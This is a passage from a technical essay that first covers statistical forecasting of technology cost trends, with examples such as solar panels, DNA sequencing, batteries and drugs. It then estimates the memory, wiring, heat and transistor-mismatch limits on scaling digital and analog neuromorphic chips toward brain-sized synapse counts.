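The τ term in the bracket comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend, and it is the larger term when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Solar panels make a good example. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Their cost had changed by an average μ of −0.10 a year, with a K of 0.15, over 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years later, is:

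0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

The formula for the error gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or 0.76 on the logarithmic scale. That is too small, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones. Farmer and Lafond's correction raises it to 1.03, which multiplies or divides the price by 2.8. The forecast becomes:

| Range | Price per watt in 2030 (2013 dollars) |
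|---|---|
| Central forecast | $0.15 |
| Within one standard deviation (about 68% likely) | $0.05 to $0.42 |
| Within two standard deviations (about 95% likely) | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Solar panels have a long cost record and a clear trend, but there is still about a 5% chance that they will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond checked the method with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicts. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correction to match these errors, so the test is partly a fit, but one value worked for all 20 forecast lengths. Beyond about 11 years, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast, though there were fewer data at that range.

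The original sample had 66 technologies, but 13, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, were dropped because they showed no statistically significant improvement. The test therefore shows how well one can forecast technologies already known to have improved, but it does not estimate the chance that a new technology will start improving.

The trend method has an advantage over asking experts. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They suggest using both the trend method and expert forecasts.

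### Why some technologies improve faster

The rates that Farmer and Lafond measured span a huge range:

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
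| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 35 years |

One explanation is how strongly a product's parts depend on each other. McNerney and colleagues imagine a product in which changing any part affects the cost of d parts, including itself. An engineer picks a part at random, tries a new version, and keeps the change only if the affected parts become cheaper in total. After many attempts:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

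The constant γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1, the total number of attempts must double to halve the cost if the parts are independent, grow eightfold if each change affects three parts, and grow 64-fold if it affects six. The number of parts has no effect on the rate of improvement in the long run, so a chip with billions of transistors can improve quickly as long as changing one does not disrupt the others.

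If some parts have more connections than others, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. Progress then comes in occasional large steps, when someone improves that part, rather than as a steady exponential, even though the engineers work the same way throughout.

Real engineers choose changes deliberately, and they can redesign a product so that its parts interfere less. In chips, the digital abstraction lets a designer replace one circuit without disturbing its neighbours, as long as the new circuit still produces clear 0s and 1s. Machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts. Basnet and Magee give the example of a transmitter and receiver, which must be matched for energy to pass efficiently between them, so neither can change alone. Chip manufacturing is also highly interdependent, which is one reason the industry needed roadmaps.

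Another explanation is how performance changes with size. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, but its cost grows mainly with its surface area, so a furnace 10% larger in each direction gives about 10% more capacity per dollar. Computers, by contrast, improve when their parts get smaller. Under the old scaling rules, transistors 10% smaller in each direction also switched faster, so the same volume could do about 37% more computing.

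Basnet and Magee combine both effects in one formula:

rate of improvement = K × A/d

In this formula, K is the rate at which useful ideas accumulate across all technologies, A is the exponent relating performance to size, and d is again the number of parts that each change affects. Integrated circuits have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines. A is at least three times larger for circuits, so differences in d would have to explain the remaining factor of about two. That is plausible, but comparing two technologies cannot test a formula with two adjustable quantities. Basnet and Magee also mention a test of d using patent data and describe it as supportive, but they report a positive correlation between d and the rate of improvement, while the formula requires a negative one. This may be a slip in the wording.

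The formula treats A as fixed for each technology, but the history of chips suggests that it can change. As long as smaller transistors were also faster, computing per unit volume rose with the cube of the reduction in size. Once clock speeds stalled, only the number of transistors kept rising, so A fell from three to two. By the formula, the same flow of ideas would then produce a third less improvement each year.

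### DNA sequencing, batteries and new drugs

People most often compare Moore's law with DNA sequencing, which improved faster than transistors did over the years in the table. Much of the fall in sequencing cost followed a switch around 2008 to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, a parallel process similar to printing a whole chip in one exposure. Progress was also extremely erratic, with yearly shocks (K = 0.83) almost as large as the average yearly improvement. Based on 12 yearly changes, the central forecast for the next five years would be a 67-fold fall in cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of 7-fold to 600-fold.

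Batteries improved more slowly and more steadily. Ziegler and Trancik (2021), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that the price of lithium-ion cells per unit of energy stored fell by about 13% a year from the early 1990s, or about 97% over three decades. Batteries have nothing like Dennard scaling, because they store energy in their material and a cell half the size holds about half as much. The savings came from better materials, better manufacturing and larger factories.

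Drug discovery followed an exponential trend in the opposite direction. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 the number had fallen about 80-fold. They named the trend Eroom's law, using "Moore" spelled backwards. A later analysis that Scannell co-wrote found that the decline stopped around 2010.

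During those decades, chemists learned to make and test compounds far faster, and sequencing became vastly cheaper. But a new drug has to beat the good, cheap drugs already available, and regulators demand more evidence of safety than they once did. Trials in patients still take years. Making one step of a process exponentially cheaper does little to reduce the total cost if that step was never the main obstacle.

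### Smil's objection

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, thinks Moore's law has given people false expectations of other technologies. In *Moore's Curse* (2015), an essay for IEEE Spectrum, he points out that most technologies that modern life depends on improve by only a few per cent a year. American maize yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950. The efficiency of indoor lighting rose by 2.6% a year between 1881 and 2014, a rate that doubles it every 27 years. Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1958.

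Bill Gates similarly said that exponential improvement is rare and that computers had confused people about this. Nagy and colleagues reply that computers are unusual only in how fast they improve. Gas pipelines and beer also follow Moore's formula, at a lower rate. Smil's examples are also mostly physical measures, and some of these have a limit. A solar cell can never convert more than 100% of the light that reaches it, but by Farmer and Lafond's figures the price of solar panels per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013.

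The reply is correct about the shape of the curve, but Smil's point about speed still holds. Of the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, only five became cheaper by more than 12% a year: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Those five became cheaper by at least 30% a year, and all store, process, transmit or read information. A forecaster who knows only that a technology is improving should expect a rate closer to that of solar panels or milk.

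### What to ask about a new technology

These results suggest some questions to ask before applying Moore's law to anything new.

- **What is the unit, and does it stay the same?** A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product every year. A television is not, and Farmer and Lafond warn that price records miss most of its gains in quality. A count of artificial neurons has this problem if the neurons themselves become simpler or more complex.
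- **How long is the record?** For a ten-year forecast, the expected squared error is more than twice as large with five yearly changes to learn from as with 33. Large neuromorphic machines have a usable record only since about 2014.
- **Who will buy enough of them?** If costs follow production, a forecast of cost needs a forecast of sales, which may be harder to make.
- **Which part is not improving?** Fuel accounts for about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has shown no long-term fall in 150 years. Even if everything else became free, the electricity would get only two and a half times cheaper.
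- **How far can engineers push the thing they are changing?** Coal plants turn about a third of their fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that would be a spectacular achievement, but it would match only about seven and a half years of progress in solar panels.
- **Is anyone already selling it?** *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the breakthroughs picked by MIT's *Technology Review* had a poor record, probably because the magazine looked for advances in science. It suggests watching for products that become affordable because their components, such as chips or lasers, are already improving quickly.

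## Digital artificial neurons: memory and wiring

Digital artificial neurons are made of ordinary transistors, so they shrink when ordinary chips do. But most of a digital neuromorphic chip is SRAM that stores synapse strengths, and SRAM density is growing more slowly than the other measures compared earlier. Neurons also need far more connections than logic gates do. Sending a signal takes more energy the farther it travels, and smaller transistors do little to change that.

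### From one spike to the next

The research chip ODIN shows how a digital neuron works in a simple form. Frenkel, Lefebvre and colleagues (2018), in *A 0.086-mm² 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor*, gave it 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses, enough to connect every neuron to every neuron. The chip does not have 256 separate neuron circuits. It has one SRAM for the neurons, another for the synapses, and one set of update circuits that all the neurons share. Each spike sets off this sequence:

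1. The spike arrives as an address, an 8-bit number that identifies the neuron that sent it.
2. The controller picks a receiving neuron and reads its stored value, which represents the voltage across a real neuron's membrane.
3. It reads the strength of the synapse between the two neurons.
4. The update circuit adds this strength to the stored value and compares the result with the threshold.
5. If the result is below the threshold, the controller writes it back to memory. Otherwise it writes back a reset value, and the chip sends out the receiving neuron's own address as a new spike.
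6. The controller repeats steps 2 to 5 for every other neuron.

Each of these synaptic operations takes two clock cycles, so the chip needs 512 cycles to process one spike. Each synapse has four bits, three for its strength and one that switches learning on or off. Each read of the synapse memory returns 32 bits, enough for eight synapses.

A real neuron's voltage also drifts back towards its resting level between spikes. A digital chip stores this voltage as a number in SRAM, which does not change on its own, so the chip needs a clock to trigger the leak at regular intervals. This requires extra circuitry and power (*The importance of space and time in neuromorphic cognitive agents*, 2019).

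### The leaky integrate-and-fire equation

Most digital chips use some version of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) describes it as a simple electrical filter, made of a resistor and a capacitor, with a threshold and a reset:

τ × dV/dt = −V + R × I

V is the voltage above its resting level, I is the input current and R is the membrane resistance. The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. *Syn2Logic* (Podobas, 2026) presents software that turns such equations directly into circuit designs.

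A digital chip advances the equation in steps:

V(next) = λ × V(now) + the strengths of all synapses that received a spike

Here λ is the fraction of the voltage that remains after one step. If τ is 10 milliseconds and each step lasts 1 millisecond, about a tenth leaks away per step, so λ is about 0.9. Suppose the threshold is 100, synapse A has a strength of 40 and synapse B has a strength of 30. The chip stores whole numbers, so it rounds down after each leak.

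| Step | Left after the leak | Input | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A: 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 36 | B: 30 | 66 |
| 3 | 59 | none | 59 |
| 4 | 53 | A: 40 | 93 |
| 5 | 83 | B: 30 | 113, so the neuron fires and resets to 0 |

Without the leak, the value would have reached 110 at step 4 and the neuron would have fired one step earlier. The leak makes the neuron respond more strongly to spikes that arrive close together.

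Rounding introduces small errors, but they are the same on every copy of the chip. Digital neurons can therefore match a software model exactly, which Frenkel and colleagues list as an advantage. They also note that digital neurons are not very sensitive to noise or to mismatch, the random differences between devices designed to be identical. This is because the neurons represent values digitally, as any other logic circuit does.

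### One circuit for hundreds of neurons

Transistors switch so much faster than real neurons fire that one circuit can serve many neurons in turn. *MorphIC* (Frenkel, Legat and Bol, 2019) describes a later chip with four cores, each using one circuit to update 512 neurons. If every neuron in a core fires ten times a second and each spike goes to all 512, the circuit must perform 512 × 10 × 512, or about 2.6 million, synaptic operations per second. Even at its slower clock setting it can perform 27.5 million, so it could run the network about ten times faster than real time.

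*Memory Wall is not gone* (Yousefzadeh, Sohail and Varbanescu, 2026) reports that this sharing cuts the area of the logic by more than a factor of ten. Neurons cannot share memory in the same way, because the chip has to keep every neuron's value and synapse strengths at all times. In recent chips, memory takes up more than 80% of the area. On MorphIC, synapses take up 66% of the area, neurons 17% and the controllers 0.4%.

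The number of neurons on a chip is therefore mostly a measure of its memory, and designers can raise that number without improving the technology. ODIN's 32 kilobytes of synapse memory hold 256 four-bit synapses for each of its 256 neurons. The same memory could serve four times as many neurons, 1,024, if each had only 64 synapses.

Keeping the neurons fully connected takes a lot of memory. The chip in *THOR* (2022) also uses 4-bit synapses, so N neurons need 4N² bits, and doubling the neurons quadruples the memory. The number of neurons in such a design therefore doubles only half as often as memory density does.

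Designers can also give every synapse its own circuit. In *Direct CMOS Implementation of Neuromorphic Temporal Neural Networks for Sensory Processing*, Nair, Shen and Smith (2020) used 61 logic gates per synapse, not counting the circuits for learning. The body of a neuron with p synapses needs another 5p + 8 log₂ p + 31 gates. With 1,000 synapses, that is 61,000 gates for the synapses and about 5,100 for the body, so synapses still account for more than 90% of the neuron's gates. Separate circuits also leak more power in total than shared ones, but spend less energy on reading and writing memory.

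### How much silicon a brain's synapses would need

Digital neurons benefit from better transistors without a redesign. Nair and colleagues designed their circuits for a 45-nanometre process and then estimated their size and power at 7 nanometres. An ODIN synapse takes up 0.68 square micrometres on a 28-nanometre process, including its share of the update logic. At the roughly 48 megabits per square millimetre that Hardwareluxx reports for SRAM on TSMC's A14 node, the synapse's four bits would take up about 0.083 square micrometres, an eighth as much.

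Digital neurons are equally exposed to the slowdown in SRAM. Take a machine with 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range for the human brain, and store each strength in 8 bits:

memory = 10^14 × 8 = 8 × 10^14 bits (100 terabytes)

area = 8 × 10^14 / (48 × 10^6) ≈ 16.7 million mm² = 16.7 m²

A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the synapses would fill about 236 wafers. Fitting them on one wafer would take about 7.9 doublings of density. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, that would take about 16 years.

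The 28% gain in SRAM density from N2 to A14 would take three years, based on TSMC's production dates of 2025 for N2 and 2028 for A14. At 28% per step, a 236-fold increase would take about 22 steps (1.28^22 ≈ 228), or 66 years instead of 16. The table repeats the calculation for 10^15 synapses.

| | 10^14 synapses | 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 16.7 m² | 167 m² |
| 300 mm wafers | 236 | 2,360 |
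| Time to fit on one wafer, doubling every 2 years | 16 years | 22 years |
| Time to fit on one wafer, 28% every 3 years | 66 years | 94 years |

Using a node that is not yet in mass production changes the results little. TSMC lists SRAM at 38.1 megabits per square millimetre on a 2-nanometre process, and 10^14 synapses would need 297 wafers at that density. The pace of density gains matters far more, and 28% is a good step by recent standards. If density doubled only every 14 years, its average pace since 2020, fitting 10^14 synapses on one wafer would take about 110 years.

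Kurzweil argued that an error of several orders of magnitude in the size of the brain would barely change his forecast. In this calculation, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by less than seven years at the old pace but by 28 years at the new one.

Single-layer SRAM could never fit the synapses on one wafer. Each bit would have to occupy about 88 square nanometres, a square 9.4 nanometres on a side. A standard SRAM bit needs six transistors, and imec's roadmap still has neighbouring gates 39 nanometres apart in 2038. The synapses would need several layers of memory or a different kind of device.

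The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes every bit of memory holds a useful strength. Yousefzadeh and colleagues find that the share of memory used this way rarely exceeds 30%, because cores have a fixed size that seldom fits the layers of a network, and the neurons' own values also take up space. In one image-recognition network, the synapse strengths and other parameters took up 36 megabits, less than 1% of the 4 gigabits of total memory on the 16 chips it occupied. At 30%, the 236 wafers become 786, which adds about 15 years at the slower pace.

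### Fewer bits and denser memory

Storing each strength in fewer bits reduces the area immediately. MorphIC's synapses have only one bit each, and at that precision 10^14 synapses would fit on about 30 wafers. But this is a one-time gain, equal to three doublings, and it may make the network less accurate. *Device and System Level Design Considerations for Analog-Non-Volatile-Memory Based Neuromorphic Architectures* (Eryilmaz, Kuzum and colleagues, 2015) cites simulations in which 5 or 6 bits were enough for some tasks. In one of them, reducing the precision from 64 bits to 5 after training lowered recognition accuracy from 91.9% to 89.4%.

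A denser type of memory has a similar effect. Memory with ten times the density would cut the 236 wafers to 24, saving almost seven years of density improvements at the old pace or 28 at the new one. After that, progress would depend on how fast the new memory improved. Imec expects memory in the interposer to reach 300 megabits per square millimetre around 2041, and at that density 10^14 synapses would need 38 wafers.

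MRAM, one candidate already in production, stores bits magnetically and keeps them when the power is off. On a 22-nanometre process, large blocks of MRAM take up less than 0.1 square micrometres per bit, or more than 10 megabits per square millimetre, according to Yousefzadeh and colleagues. That is denser than SRAM on the same process but much less dense than SRAM on A14. Reading a bit from MRAM takes thousands of femtojoules, compared with about 5 to 80 for SRAM, and writing a bit to MRAM takes 20 to 30 times as much energy as reading one.

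If each of 10^14 synapses receives one spike per second and the chip reads all 8 bits each time, reading them at 80 femtojoules per bit takes 64 watts, three times the power of the whole brain. At 2,000 femtojoules per bit, a plausible figure for MRAM, it takes 1,600 watts.

SRAM, however, leaks power even when nothing reads it. MorphIC has 288 kilobytes of memory and leaks 45 microwatts at its lower voltage, or about 19 picowatts per bit if the memory accounts for all of the leakage. At that rate, 8 × 10^14 bits would leak about 15 kilowatts. This is only a rough guide because MorphIC uses an old 65-nanometre process, but it suggests that a memory that leaks less could use less power overall, even if each read takes more energy, when the chip rarely reads most synapses. Yousefzadeh and colleagues recommend combining small, efficient memories for values that change constantly with dense ones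 for synaptic strengths that seldom change.

### Thousands of connections per neuron

A logic gate typically sends its output to a handful of other gates, while Frenkel and colleagues estimate that a biological neuron receives input through roughly 100 to 10,000 synapses. Chips don't have room to give every connection its own wire, so their neurons share wires and take turns sending addresses, with eight wires being enough to identify any of 256 neurons.

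Sharing wires saves space, but the chip then has to store where each spike should go. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, more than four times as many as storing the strength of a synapse. If every synapse stored a full address, the machine would need about 1,330 wafers instead of 236.

MorphIC avoids this by restricting which connections are possible, so all of a neuron's outgoing connections take only 27 bits. A neuron can reach all 512 neurons in its own core, 512 in each of the other three cores, and at most four synapses on one other chip. Most connections in the brain are also local, so the compromise is reasonable, but such a machine could not reproduce every possible wiring diagram.

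The restriction also means that sending spikes over short distances takes little energy. Sending a spike from one MorphIC core to another takes about 1.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to a simulation, and the spike then sets off 512 synaptic operations at 30 picojoules each. Between chips, each hop takes 9 picojoules, not counting the circuits that drive the chip's external connections. A spike that makes the maximum of six hops uses 54 picojoules and may reach only one synapse, in which case delivering it takes more energy than the synaptic operation it sets off.

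### The price of distance

Sending a bit along a wire takes energy because the wire acts as an unwanted capacitor that the chip has to charge, as *Neuromorphic engineering* explains. With Ho and colleagues' figure of 2 picofarads per centimetre and a supply of 0.7 volts, capacitance times voltage squared gives:

energy per millimetre = 0.2 picofarads × 0.7² ≈ 0.1 picojoules

Moving one bit one millimetre takes about five times as much energy as adding two 32-bit numbers. Capacitance per unit length and voltage are both nearly fixed, so the remaining way to save energy is to shorten the wires.

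The 236 wafers from the earlier example would cover a square about 4 metres wide if laid flat. If each of 86 billion neurons sent one 37-bit address over 2 metres of wire every second, the wires alone would use about 640 watts, even with each spike going to only one place.

Distance also affects energy use inside a memory. In a 22-nanometre process, the energy to access one SRAM bit rises from about 5 femtojoules in a block of a thousand bits to about 80 in a block of a million, because the larger block has longer lines. Smaller blocks use less energy but more area, since each needs its own control circuits. In one example from Eryilmaz and colleagues, replacing an array of 128 by 128 synapses with four arrays of 32 by 32 cut the wire energy by 60%. Smaller arrays also have to exchange more spikes, which offsets part of the saving. Spikes between larger arrays have to travel further, and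 *Energy Scaling Advantages of Resistive Memory Crossbar Based Computation* notes that the energy of sending a spike between cores grows with the width of the core.

The brain has the same problem. Communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, according to *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021). The comparison leaves out other uses of energy, such as changing the strengths of synapses, so it does not give communication's share of the brain's total energy. It also depends on what counts as computation. Still, it suggests that copying the brain's layout would not make the energy used for communication small compared with the energy used for computation.

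*Beyond scaling* describes how brains have coped with wiring that grows faster than the number of neurons it connects, and so takes up more and more room in a larger brain. Rodent brains stay small, while in primates a smaller share of neurons keeps long-range connections as the brain gets larger. Chip designers can copy either approach, but the first means fewer neurons and the second means fewer distant connections.

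### Flat and stacked designs

How much energy a larger network needs depends on whether its designers can build upwards. Boahen (2022), in *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, analysed a machine in which every neuron has its own output wire, as long as the machine is wide, plus one short piece of wire for each connection. He assumed that wires fill most of the space and that a signal's energy is proportional to the distance it travels. The total amount of wire, W, is then:

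W = M × (W^(1/D) + n)

M is the number of neurons and n is the number of connections per neuron. D is 2 for a flat chip and 3 for a stacked one. W^(1/D) is the width of the machine, because W units of wire fill a square of width √W or a cube of width ∛W.

Boahen gives an example with 256 neurons and 80 connections each. The table adds a machine with ten times as many neurons, each also with 80 connections.

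| Neurons | Wire in a flat machine | Wire in a stacked machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102,400 | 28,280 | 3.6 |
| 2,560 | 6,960,000 | 392,000 | 17.7 |

Building the machine with ten times as many neurons takes 68 times as much wire in the flat design but only 14 times as much in the stacked one. In larger machines, the long output wires make up most of the total, and its growth approaches M² for a flat design and M^1.5 for a stacked one, where M is the number of neurons. If the same fraction of neurons signals each time, energy grows at the same rate as the total wire.

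Energy per synapse need not rise as the machine gets wider if the number of connections per neuron also grows, because in Boahen's analysis the number of synapses then grows as fast as the amount of wire. But if the number of connections per neuron stays fixed, energy per synapse rises as a flat machine gets larger. A forecast that multiplies the energy of today's synapse by 10^14 leaves out this increase.

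Existing chips share wires, so their energy use grows more slowly than M². Boahen calculates that energy in a flat chip with shared address wires grows as M^1.75 × log M. Each spike must be sent as a whole address instead of a single signal, so sharing saves energy only above about 200,000 neurons. Energy grows even more slowly in a stacked machine with separate wires.

### Heat and the number of active neurons

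Chipmakers are starting to stack memory. TSMC's roadmap includes stacked SRAM for A14 from 2029, according to Hardwareluxx. Yousefzadeh and colleagues discuss building layers of non-volatile memory directly above the logic, which would shorten the path between them to a few micrometres. Stacking 236 layers would fit the synapses from the earlier example into the area of one wafer, but manufacturers would still have to make the same amount of memory. The cost per synapse would therefore fall only if each extra layer were cheaper than a separate wafer.

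A stack also has less surface through which to lose heat. In Boahen's analysis, the heat from a stacked machine with M neurons grows as M^1.5, while its surface grows only as M. A machine with 100 times as many neurons produces 1,000 times as much heat and has 100 times the surface, so each square centimetre must shed ten times as much heat. To stay at the same temperature, the machine needs sparser activity, with the share of neurons signalling at once cut to a tenth. Total energy then grows only in proportion to M. A flat machine avoids this restriction because its surface grows as fast as its heat output.

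If the 236-layer stack leaked 15 kilowatts and shed that heat through one face of the wafer, it would give off about 22 watts per square centimetre before any neuron fired. An Nvidia H100 sheds about 86, based on the 700 watts and 814 square millimetres that Katti and colleagues list. At ODIN's 12.7 picojoules per synaptic operation, the stack would reach the H100's level if every synapse received about 36 spikes a second. The inner layers would be hotter than the surface because their heat has to pass through the other layers. A network in which each synapse received one or two spikes a second could stay well below the H100's level, but running it 100 times faster would exceed that level.

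## Analog neurons and new memory devices

A digital neuron needs thousands of transistors for arithmetic that a real neuron does with the physics of its membrane. Analog circuits do this arithmetic with the physics of silicon. A shared wire adds currents, and a capacitor keeps a running total. New memory devices do the work of synapses by multiplying signals inside the memory. Both approaches can save a lot of energy or area once, but the saving is harder to repeat because an analog signal carries information in its magnitude and loses some of it when the circuit shrinks.

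### A transistor that works like an ion channel

A neuron's membrane contains ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through. The atoms have a range of thermal energies, and only the most energetic get over the energy barrier in their way. A change in voltage raises or lowers the barrier, so the current through many channels together changes exponentially with voltage. A transistor below its threshold voltage follows the same kind of law:

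I = I₀ × 10^(V/S)

V is the gate voltage, I₀ is the current when V is zero, and S is at least 60 millivolts at room temperature. This current is the subthreshold leakage that stopped Dennard scaling. Digital designers try to get rid of it, while Carver Mead proposed using it as the signal.

An exponential law is useful because adding voltages multiplies currents. If one voltage makes the current ten times larger and another makes it five times larger, their sum makes it 50 times larger. Adding currents is even simpler, because currents that flow into the same wire combine, by Kirchhoff's law. A capacitor at the end of the wire stores their total over time. If the charge can also leak away, the circuit becomes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described earlier.

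In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead calculated where a digital chip's energy went. One operation took about 10⁻⁷ joules, a million times the energy needed to switch a single transistor. A factor of 100 came from charging wires, and the remaining factor of 10,000 came from the many transistors that switched during each operation. Keeping data local could reduce much of the first factor in either digital or analog circuits. Removing the second required using the physics of the transistor itself to perform the operation.

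Mead's evidence came from working chips. One chip imitated the retina with about 100,000 devices and used about 10⁻¹¹ joules for the equivalent of one operation. A digital design using the same technology needed 10,000 times as much energy. Mead estimated that the brain uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation.

Digital chips have since caught up. According to Ho and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit calculation, less than a tenth of the retina chip's figure. The operations are not equivalent, but the comparison shows how a one-time gain can disappear when the competing technology keeps improving.

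The gain can also be much smaller than 10,000-fold. *Computing with hardware neurons* (2016) cites two neurons designed for the same 65-nanometre process. One counted input pulses digitally and used 41 picojoules, while the other collected them on a capacitor and used 2. At the recent rate of Koomey's law, a 20-fold saving takes about 12 years.

### Why a slow neuron needs a large capacitor

In 1965, Moore's doubts about analog circuits went beyond the energy stored in capacitors and inductors. He thought resistors and capacitors made from semiconductor material would suit only uses that needed little precision. He pictured future radio amplifiers as small integrated stages separated by relatively large tuning elements. He was more hopeful about amplifiers that compare two signals, because neighbouring components on a chip match each other well.

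For a neuron, the difficulty with capacitors is timing. A steady current I takes this long to change a capacitor's voltage by V:

time = C × V / I

*Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* gives typical values of 1 picofarad for the capacitance, 1 volt for the voltage change and 1 nanoamp for the current. With these values, the change takes a millisecond. This is close to the pace of a real neuron, so the circuit can process sound or movement as it happens.

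Capacitance depends on area divided by insulator thickness. *Transistor matching in analog CMOS applications* (1998) gives a thickness of 3.3 nanometres for a 180-nanometre process. Silicon dioxide that thin provides about 10 femtofarads per square micrometre, so a 1-picofarad capacitor takes up almost 100 square micrometres. Four bits of SRAM on TSMC's A14 node would take up less than a thousandth of that area.

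Halving a capacitor's length and width, with the same insulator, cuts its capacitance to a quarter. The current must then also fall to a quarter to keep the same timing. After five halvings, it is about 1 picoamp, or some six million electrons a second. Designers can set a current that small, but eventually they cannot distinguish it from the currents leaking through nearby transistors. They can instead let the neuron run faster.

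*A 1.6-fJ/Spike Subthreshold Analog Spiking Neuron in 28 nm CMOS* (2024) describes a neuron of this faster kind. Its capacitor is only 3.47 femtofarads, about 290 times smaller than a picofarad, and the whole neuron covers 34 square micrometres. It runs on 250 millivolts and fires up to 300,000 times a second. The high rate helps lower the energy per spike to 1.6 femtojoules, because it spreads the circuit's constant power use over more spikes. The same circuit firing ten times a second would use more energy per spike.

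Analog circuits whose transistors operate above the threshold voltage can run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than biological neurons, which lets researchers simulate a year of brain development in a day or less. This speed is of little use in a robot, because the circuit's response to one event fades long before the next event arrives.

Storing synaptic strengths on capacitors takes far more space than storing them digitally. *Computing with hardware neurons* describes a 90-nanometre design in which the body of the neuron occupies 442 square micrometres and the synapse 4,823. A synapse on the digital chip ODIN occupies 0.68 square micrometres, about 7,000 times less. ODIN's finer manufacturing process accounts for only about a factor of ten of that difference.

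### Halving the sides doubles the spread

Mismatch limits shrinking more severely than capacitors do. IEEE's *Transistor Mismatch* distinguishes it from process variation, which shifts all the devices on a wafer in the same direction. Mismatch is random and local, so two transistors a few micrometres apart can differ noticeably. Marcel Pelgrom and colleagues published the standard rule for it in 1989:

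σ = A / √(W × L)

Here σ is the typical difference (one standard deviation) in threshold voltage between two adjacent transistors of the same design. W and L are the width and length of the gate, and A is a constant set by the manufacturing process.

Most of the mismatch comes from random variation in the number of impurity atoms under the gate. If a region holds 10,000 atoms on average, the number typically varies by about 100, or 1%. A region a quarter of that size holds 2,500 on average, and the number varies by about 50, or 2%. Halving a gate's length and width therefore doubles the relative spread.

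*Process Variation and Pelgrom's Law* (Sheikholeslami, 2015) gives an example with a spread of 6 millivolts and a gate voltage 200 millivolts above the threshold. The table extends this example to smaller gates and to transistors below the threshold, where the current changes tenfold for every 60 millivolts.

| Gate sides | Gate area | Threshold spread | Typical current difference above threshold | Typical current difference below threshold |
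|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 6 mV | 6% | 26% |
| Half | 1/4 | 12 mV | 12% | 58% |
| Quarter | 1/16 | 24 mV | 24% | 150% |

The transistors that behave most like ion channels are therefore the most sensitive to mismatch. After two halvings, the currents in two supposedly identical transistors typically differ by a factor of 2.5. A digital circuit can tolerate much of this variation because it only has to distinguish a 0 from a 1.

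New manufacturing processes used to help limit the spread, since the constant A falls as the gate insulator gets thinner. If A falls in proportion to the insulator's thickness, halving every dimension leaves the spread at 6 millivolts. Under Dennard scaling, however, the signal voltage also halves, so the error doubles as a share of the signal. And the ordinary silicon dioxide insulator stopped getting thinner in the early 2000s.

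To keep accuracy constant within one process, designers must keep the gate area constant, so they cannot fit more analog neurons on a chip by printing finer gates. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* therefore rates the potential to benefit from new nodes as low for analog circuits and high for digital ones.

Analog circuits can still start with a large advantage in area. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) estimates that an analog version of its accelerator at 45 nanometres needs only slightly more area than a digital version scaled to 5 nanometres. But most of the extra area comes from the amplifiers and comparators in the analog neurons, the parts that mismatch makes hardest to shrink.

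### Learning around bad parts

Mead pointed out that brains have mismatched components too. No two light receptors in an eye are equally sensitive, and no two synapses are equally strong, but the eye works because it adapts. An early version of the silicon retina produced a random pattern under uniform light because its transistors differed. In a later version, each pixel corrected itself under ultraviolet light, which moved charge onto or off an insulated gate until all the outputs approached the same level. The charge stayed there when the light went off.

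Kwabena Boahen of Stanford also argues for tolerating faults. Collins reports in *As Moore's law nears its physical limits* that Boahen expects about 4% of the smallest transistors to fail, and finds that circuits mixing analog and digital signals cope with failures better. Boahen also calculates that Neurogrid, his laboratory's mixed-signal machine, would be 20 times as efficient as IBM's digital TrueNorth if both used 28-nanometre transistors. The calculation assumes that Neurogrid's analog circuits would still work well at that size.

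Redundancy alone does not solve the problem. Halving the sides of a neuron doubles the spread in its output, and averaging four of these smaller neurons brings the spread back to its original level. But the four together take up as much area as the original neuron. Sheikholeslami explains Pelgrom's rule the same way, treating a wide transistor as several narrow ones side by side, with their thresholds averaged.

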